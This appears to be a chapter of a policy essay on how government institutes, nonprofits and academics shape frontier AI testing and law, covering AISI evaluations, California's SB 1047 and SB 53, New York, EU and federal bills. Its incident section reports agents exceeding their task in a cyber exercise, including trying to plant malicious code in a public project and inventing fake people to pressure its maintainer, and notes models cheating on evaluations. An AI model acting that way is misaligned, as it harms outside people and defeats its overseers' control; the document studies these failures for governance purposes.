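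The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test and reports that METR also carried out an assessment. The institutes published their summary four weeks after the release. It did not mention any change that Anthropic had made in response, and the institutes had not asked for one. They warned readers not to take the results as a sign of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. The test had no pass mark. METR's design for a responsible scaling policy includes a response to whatever the evaluation finds, but in this case the response was entirely up to Anthropic.

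Developers have since reported making more use of the institutes. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary work with AISI and CAISI to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The British government goes further in the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, where it claims that AISI's findings help companies account for risks in deployment decisions. Developers probably do fix the jailbreaks AISI finds, since the fixes protect their products and they don't have to pay for the search. Cooperation would be much harder to sustain if a finding justified holding back a profitable model.

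### Tools and methods that others use

Some of the institutes' work doesn't require access to unreleased models. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for writing and running evaluations. The user supplies the tasks and the standard for a correct answer. Inspect handles much of the rest, including prompting the model, giving it tools and running conversations over several turns, and it can have another model grade the answers. AISI later added dozens of ready-made evaluations and a toolkit for building sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where an agent can act without touching real systems. In June 2026 it also made public parts of the research software behind its own tests, under the name Engineering Playbook.

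Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. They think it could become the standard for companies and public bodies if the government keeps supporting it. AISI didn't need any developer's permission to write the software, and people adopt it because it saves them work, so outsiders can shape practice this way. But common software only standardizes how people run tests, and doesn't require developers to run them or act on the results.

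AISI has also worked on the methods themselves. It published a template for part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its benchmark RepliBench measures whether models can replicate on their own, which ARC Evals first tested for in 2023. Some of AISI's most useful results are about how tests mislead. In 2026 it found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that the usual caps on an agent's computing power change its measured capability and the apparent pace of frontier progress. Evidently, a group can find such problems without training frontier models. In October 2026 AISI also published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

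UK AISI's best-known publication is probably the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which draws on tests of language models released between 2022 and October 2025, in cybersecurity and other areas relevant to security. By the end of 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 leading models. Being an outsider helps it get access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given it unreleased models with the filters switched off, which they are unlikely to give each other. A frontier developer knows its own models best but would struggle to get the same access to other developers' models.

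The public sees much less than AISI does. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that the institute had tested 22 models, which it did not name, and published detailed evaluations of only two. It had made 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards, and every model proved vulnerable. Readers can learn from these totals that safeguards are generally weak, but not which company's are weakest, so the totals put little pressure on any one developer.

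### Testing with and without permission

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet test needed Anthropic's consent. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, seem to let testers work without the developer's consent. The joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a good case for examining how far this is true.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 never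 reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders and the model didn't have to avoid setting off alarms, so the result shows a danger to small, badly protected businesses rather than to a bank. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

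The assessment was quick, and the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. They place models on a common scale of cyber ability, where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, raising an even chance to about 91%. They had to estimate Kimi K3's position from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models.

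The comparison with American models also needed permission, because the institutes tested those models with some safeguards switched off, which members of the public cannot do. This prevented refusals from hiding what the models could do. Someone without that access could have measured Kimi K3, but would have found it much harder to say how far behind the frontier it was.

Defenders can use the gap between closed and open-weight models to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before Kimi K3's weights were due, estimated the gap at four to seven months. AISI compared the release date of a leading open-weight model with those of closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a gap of four months. On the longer simulated attacks,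 it only matched Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a gap of seven months. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate has several limitations. AISI had less confidence in the seven-month figure because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test on. It also did not try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse than a seven-month-old model on "The Last Ones". The comparison includes closed models only up to February 2026. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. It was uncertain whether open-weight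 models would match those jumps as quickly.

The gap also roughly indicates how much a tester gains from a developer's permission. Without it, a group could test closed models only once they were public, and only with their filters on. If it relied on open-weight models instead, it would first see a given level of cyber ability about four to seven months after closed models reached it. Testing an open-weight model may also come too late to change anything. The developer of a closed model can tighten its filters, ban users or withdraw it, but nobody can do that with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights. Testing an open-weight model therefore doesn't require the developer's consent, but it also gives the tester no influence over the developer.

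### Executive Order 14409 and its secret threshold

In the US, the April models changed official policy. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach after Anthropic said that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for a public release. CAISI started a new round of voluntary evaluations, and the administration considered making government reviews of all new models mandatory. This is evidence that frontier developers have influence, because an administration that had dismissed security reviews as a burden changed its mind after a company warned it about the company's own product.

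President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. A small group of national security officials develops classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks a participating developer to give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to its first outside users, "trusted partners" such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

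The structure resembles a responsible scaling policy, except that the government sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. A developer can still decline to take part.

The Federation objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standards and decide which models meet them, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. It also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, check the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. Officials would keep the final decision.

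Secrecy is easy to justify, because a detailed public list of dangerous cyber capabilities might help attackers. But it also makes norms harder to set. METR's template for safety policies spread partly because any company could read and copy it. Foreign governments, university researchers and companies outside the scheme cannot copy a secret threshold or argue that it is too high.

### AISI's testing incident

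UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet during a cybersecurity exercise. The institute's security team discovered this on 28 July 2026, after noticing unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of resulting harm.

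AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters, so the agents had not escaped from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI admitted that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It also had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran.

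The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. By then it could resume most of its work, and it also planned an independent review by METR. Later that month, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and Anthropic ran a separate analysis.

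OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, in which agents did things their operators had not intended. Building a model evidently does not teach a company how to contain it, which weakens the argument a defender of frontier developers might make, that this incident happened because the testers had not built the system. The incident does cast doubt on the assumption that outside testing can only add safety, because each evaluator with privileged access adds another place where a powerful model runs with its filters off.

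### The dispute over who sees a model first

While AISI was repairing its systems, it also lost some of its access. On 9 September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had, for the first time, released its newest restricted model without sending it to AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), AISI would not get to test these three models either.

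Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, a senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that the developers were "American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic appeared to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it had said that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access as fast as possible.

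The White House could have asked for access at the same time as AISI instead of before it. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a government will understandably want to patch its own systems before many other people have the model. But Britain is a close ally with an agreement to share access, and AISI's tests produce the kind of information that defenders need.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which was also a move away from the administration's earlier resistance to binding rules.

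Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models, since AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. AISI still had some access to American models. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of the kind seen in July more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Even so, an American office had been able to interrupt the most important work of a British institute with over 100 technical staff by making a request.

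### Whether state power replaces frontier experience

For testing frontier models, public money has gone a long way towards replacing experience of building them. AISI started with no team and went on to find weaknesses in every leading model it examined, without training a frontier model itself. But it hired people who had worked at companies that do, so the state may have bought some of that experience.

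Technical skill made AISI worth having as a tester, but it didn't decide who got access to the models. By September 2026 AISI had three years of testing experience, a large staff and software that American evaluators had adopted. None of this helped when the White House objected. The companies were on American territory, so the US government had jurisdiction over them, and they had reason to worry about what it might do next. Earlier in the year, Bloomberg reported, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

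Parliament could try to fix this by making AISI testing a legal condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. The institute would then no longer have to rely on developers' goodwill. But in a dispute like September's, a developer facing contradictory demands from two governments could satisfy both by launching later in Britain or not at all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and do more work that doesn't require it, such as setting requirements for private testing firms and researching verification. This is sensible advice for a country in Britain's position, but following it means accepting that others will decide which unreleased models the institute sees.

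The dependence is weaker for the US government. Its scheme is formally voluntary, yet it was apparently able to change what two frontier developers did by asking. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a fellow developer can influence the industry. But it is a less reassuring example of norm-setting, because the White House used its influence to suspend a safety practice that both companies had followed for years.

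Anthropic's sympathy did not help AISI much. The company argues more openly than most of its rivals for letting outsiders inspect frontier models, and in the same month it proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators. But it was also the first developer known to have withheld a model from AISI under the new American policy. A company that needs its government's approval to sell its products can be unable to protect a norm it sincerely supports.

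## How nonprofits and academics shaped frontier AI laws

METR and AISI relied on developers' goodwill for access, but a law doesn't depend on it. In 2024 three advocacy groups tried to get one passed in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered. Their bill failed, but a narrower one passed the following year. New York then enacted a similar law, outside experts wrote a detailed code for the EU, and by late 2026 a bill was before Congress. People who don't train frontier models did most of the drafting, but developers had more influence over which provisions survived.

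### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea or helped write the text. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) named three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice (now Encode), a youth organisation concerned with harms from AI.

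The version before that committee covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), and any model with similar abilities. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. If it couldn't, it had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and hold back if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill resembled METR's design for a responsible scaling policy, except that it was mandatory.

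By June, the bill had dropped the odd requirement that developers certify a model before it existed. The June version applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It required outside audits from 2028 and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost, or 30% for repeat violations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called these requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

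Most developers opposed the bill anyway. Meta told lawmakers that it would deter innovation and discourage companies from releasing open models, since they might be liable for how others used them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google and Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers at length, and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter with the incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of safe development but argued that federal agencies should handle the risk of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow the industry. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, was the exception and announced his support for the bill in late August.

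Academics were also divided over SB 1047, which outsiders had written. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and a group of researchers from across the University of California opposed it, and opposition from outsiders like them helped to defeat it. The University of California group called the bill's public benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" in a statement quoted by the state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber, 2024).

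Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic's requests included abolishing the Frontier Model Division, removing the references to perjury, no longer requiring cloud companies to check who was buying large amounts of computing power, and limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

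Wiener accepted most of this on 15 August, though the checks on cloud customers stayed. Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the Division and gave its most important duties to an existing agency. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, the usual test in negligence cases, rather than give "reasonable assurance". The bill became more open in one respect, because developers now had to publish the safety protocols they would have sent to the Division, with redactions, and give the attorney general the full text on request.

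Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. Anthropic had persuaded a legislator to rewrite his bill in under a month, which is good evidence that lawmakers listen to frontier developers. But most of the changes it won weakened enforcement before any harm occurred. This may have made the bill easier to pass, and both houses passed it at the end of August over the objections of Meta, Google and OpenAI. Newsom vetoed it a month later.

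He gave several reasons in a veto message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes at length. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He explicitly rejected an argument close to OpenAI's main one, that California had no role in regulating risks to national security.

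The first two reasons don't fit well with the law he signed a year later, which also applied only to the largest models and also ignored the setting in which people use them. The weight of SB 1047's duties and the number of people urging a veto probably mattered more. Besides the companies, those people included Nancy Pelosi and other California members of Congress, as OpenAI had pointed out in its letter.

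### The expert report behind SB 53

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for the analysis he had found missing: Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li was a reassuring choice for the industry because she had opposed SB 1047 and had once been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. But none of the report's listed authors worked for a frontier developer. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released the final version in June.

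In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) did not endorse or oppose any bill. They accepted one premise of the case for building frontier models, that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how dangerous they are. But their main argument was that because developers also have a product to sell, the law should make them disclose what they know and somebody independent should check it, an approach they called "trust but verify". They pointed to tobacco companies, which knew the most about their product but funded public statements that stressed uncertainty while their own research confirmed the harm. They also cited ExxonMobil, which called global warming projections speculative while its own researchers forecast warming with 63–83% accuracy.

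In July 2025 Wiener added many of these ideas to SB 53, until then a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Encode AI (2025), which sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action and a new nonprofit called the Secure AI Project, said that the amendments would codify the experts' recommendations. The final text follows some of them much more closely than others:

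| What the expert report favoured | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Public disclosure of risks, safeguards, security practices, testing and sources of training data | Large developers publish a safety framework, plus a report with each new model; nothing on training data |
| Independent checks on developers' safety claims | Developers describe how they use outside assessors, but need not use any |
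| Legal protection for outside evaluators | Nothing |
| Protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Covers employees who work on the most serious risks, but not contractors |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers report within 15 days; members of the public may report too |
| Thresholds that officials can revise, and that don't depend on company size alone | 10^26 operations, with the full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue; a state department recommends updates each year |
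| Attention to risks from models in use inside the company | Large developers send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months |

The main part of the law is the safety framework, in which a large developer has to explain how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state doesn't say what the framework's answers should be, but it can fine a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it. A developer may still weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

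The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that lost control of a model but regained it before anybody got hurt would therefore often have nothing to report.

### How SB 53 became law

Opponents of SB 1047 also disliked SB 53, but they had less to object to because it created no regulator, did not forbid the release of dangerous models and added no new liability for harm. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, they mostly lobbied in private and complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

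Wiener narrowed the bill again in September to meet their concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the model's cost, which would have come to at least $10 million because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million.

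Losing the audits was probably the experts' biggest defeat, because they had argued from history that disclosure doesn't work unless someone checks it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups used the expert report against the bill, quoting its warning that thresholds based on a company's size can miss small developers with dangerous models, such as DeepSeek. This was a fair reading of the report, but a little hypocritical, because the higher revenue threshold had been a concession to the bill's opponents.

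Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. It contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the two trade groups that opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

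Anthropic may also have influenced the text of SB 53. On 7 July 2025, two days before Wiener announced his amendments, it published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The proposal called for requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, and for making it illegal to lie about compliance. It suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, the figure that SB 53 used until September. The proposal and the bill overlap heavily, but the experts had released their draft in March, and SB 1047 had contained a duty to publish safety protocols since August 2024. SB 53 also went further than Anthropic's proposal by requiring incident reports to the state and summaries of internal risks. Most likely, everyone involved drew on one another's work.

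The Senate had approved the smaller version of the bill 37–0 in May. The Assembly passed the final version 45–7 on 12 September (California Legislature, 2025), and the Senate agreed to it 29–8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores, an Assembly member with a background in computer science, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, and Encode campaigned for it. It was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047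 would have done.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law. The agreed version kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Anthropic took no official position while the bill was before the legislature, though its co-founder Jack Clark complained that parts of it were too broad. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version Hochul agreed to, and repeated that they would prefer a federal law. But a political action committee with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already chosen Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress.

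California's SB 53 made it easier for Hochul to sign New York's law by giving her a tested text to copy, but it also gave the industry a weaker standard to argue for. The concessions Wiener made in California in September led to lower fines in the New York law by December.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU had more leverage, because it passed a binding law first and settled the details afterwards. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". By default this covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act contains little detail on how to comply, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the writing of a code of practice. The chairs of the safety groups were Bengio; Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of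 Vienna; and Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament.

The chairs and vice-chairs of the European process came partly from the same small community that advised California. Anka Reuel of Stanford, a vice-chair, belonged to the writing group for the California report, and Bommasani and colleagues list Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another vice-chair, among the reviewers of their draft. Close to a thousand participants could comment on drafts of the European code, and the chairs held separate workshops with the developers that would have to follow it.

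The final code came out in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires a framework much like the one in SB 53, but adds several requirements that California left out. Developers must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. They must also send regulators a detailed report on each model. They must report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, and deadlines for other serious incidents extend up to 15 days.

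OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral all signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show regulators in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. No frontier developer had to volunteer first for the code to work. The companies signed because the law was coming anyway and the code was the easiest way to comply.

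In the August 2025 letter to Newsom that Transformer reported, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a narrower version, which lets the state accept compliance with a federal rule instead if that rule is at least as strict.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

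Congress had no comparable bill with a serious chance until 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first circulated a much broader draft. Industry, civil society and labour groups all criticised it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the part about catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In a release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the draft. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

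The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of requirements. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical incidents. A company that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion must also hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department.

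This verifier can see unredacted records at any time. It judges whether the company has reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds that a catastrophe may be imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal requires new evidence. Ignoring an order can cost the company $10 million a day.

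The bill would restore much of what Wiener had to give up, including independent audits and government power to stop a dangerous model. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's. In exchange, it would prevent states from making their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for such risks. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as examples of the state laws it means. If Congress later weakened the federal standard, states would have no rules of their own on these subjects to rely on.

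Anthropic's position on federal law is less clear. In June 2026, it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough and that the government should have more power to block dangerous models than any proposal then before Congress would give it. Anthropic's detailed framework (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, so a frontier developer was borrowing from a law that nonprofits had sponsored. Anthropic also called for compulsory outside evaluation and fines that rise with a company's global revenue, and it opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. But it offered only a list of options for how to block a model, and the weaker ones included making the agency go to court.

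In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act before the developer can challenge the order. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company admitted this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

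The June framework listed court enforcement as an option and suggested that policymakers could begin with lighter regulation, so the draft does not flatly contradict it. A company might also circulate a modest bill because it thinks Congress would pass nothing stronger. Still, the FRONTIER Act already had sponsors from both parties. A milder alternative from a leading developer makes the stronger bill easier to weaken, whatever the developer intended.

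### How much the laws owed to developers

A defender of building frontier models can point out that SB 53 became law with Anthropic's full endorsement, while SB 1047 failed with only a lukewarm letter from Anthropic and late support from Musk.

The two bills differed in many other ways, though. SB 53 had smaller fines, lighter duties and the backing of a report that the governor had commissioned. Any of these might explain why he signed it. The legislature didn't seem to need much persuading. It had passed SB 1047 the year before, and the Assembly's privacy committee had approved SB 53 by 10–0 before the September cuts. The endorsement may have mattered more to Newsom, who worried about driving AI companies out of the state, because a frontier developer's support made it harder to argue that the law would cripple such companies.

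Developers' existing practices probably mattered more than any endorsement. In a statement from his office, Sen. Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to turn voluntary commitments into law. By 2025 several leading developers had safety frameworks and were still competing hard, so nobody could seriously claim that writing one was impossible or ruinous. SB 53 kept SB 1047's safety protocols in the form of published frameworks. It dropped the mandatory audits, the required shutdown capability and the ban on releasing dangerous models, none of which was an established practice across the industry. This suggests that developers' existing practices limit what a legislature will readily demand of them.

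Outsiders have also set some norms for what happens inside AI companies. SB 53 made developers report incidents to the state and protected employees who warn of catastrophic danger, although Anthropic had complained in 2024 that SB 1047's whistleblower protections were too expansive. The summaries of internal risk are especially relevant because they cover models that the public may never see. Three nonprofits and a state senator achieved this, which is evidence against the claim that only developers can set such norms. Even the frameworks that California copied from developers were partly the work of outsiders, since they owed much to METR's design.

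Developers had their clearest influence as opponents. They and their trade groups got rid of the audits and most of the fines and, with Newsom's help, defeated SB 1047. Companies don't need a reputation for caution to do this. Meta and Google used lobbyists and the implied threat of taking jobs elsewhere. A safety-minded company that reached the frontier would gain similar power, and could use it to break the industry's united opposition to a bill, as Anthropic did on SB 53. But it would also have a business to protect from badly written rules, and Anthropic's requests to legislators reflect this. It asked for weaker enforcement in 2024, and its 2026 draft would have made it harder for the government to stop a model than the bill already before Congress.

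## Documentation standards and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

California's SB 53 and the EU's code both rely on developers describing their models in writing. The idea of a standard document for each model came from research on bias and fairness, about five years before the first responsible scaling policy. Many of the people who developed it worked at large AI companies, so it is not a clear example of a norm that outsiders created.

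### Datasheets and model cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who creates a dataset should answer a fixed set of questions about why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains and how they collected it. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no equivalent for datasets. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the further questions for data about people, such as whether the data came directly from them or from a third party.

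Model cards do the same for trained models. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A card has nine sections, according to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023). It starts with basic details, such as the model's version and who is responsible for it, and the model's intended uses. It then covers factors that might affect performance (such as the age of the people in a photograph), metrics, evaluation data and training data. It ends with the results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups.

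The January 2020 version of the datasheets paper lists one author at Google, four at Microsoft Research (two of whom also had posts elsewhere) and two at universities. The model cards paper had several authors at Google, including Mitchell and Gebru. Both companies trained advanced models, but the proposals didn't depend on experience of doing so. The two example cards in the model cards paper described a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes, and academics could have built either one.

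Model cards spread partly through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. By late 2025 each of the two proposals had more than 2,000 citations, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards and found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. A developer who wants users therefore has some reason to write a card even if nobody requires it.

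### From model cards to system cards

A system card covers the whole product, including the filters and monitoring around the model. OpenAI named model cards as one of the inspirations for its GPT-4 system card, but the content was very different from a smile detector's error rates and included ARC's test of whether the model could replicate on its own. Companies use the two names loosely. Anthropic, for example, called its Claude 3 document a model card.

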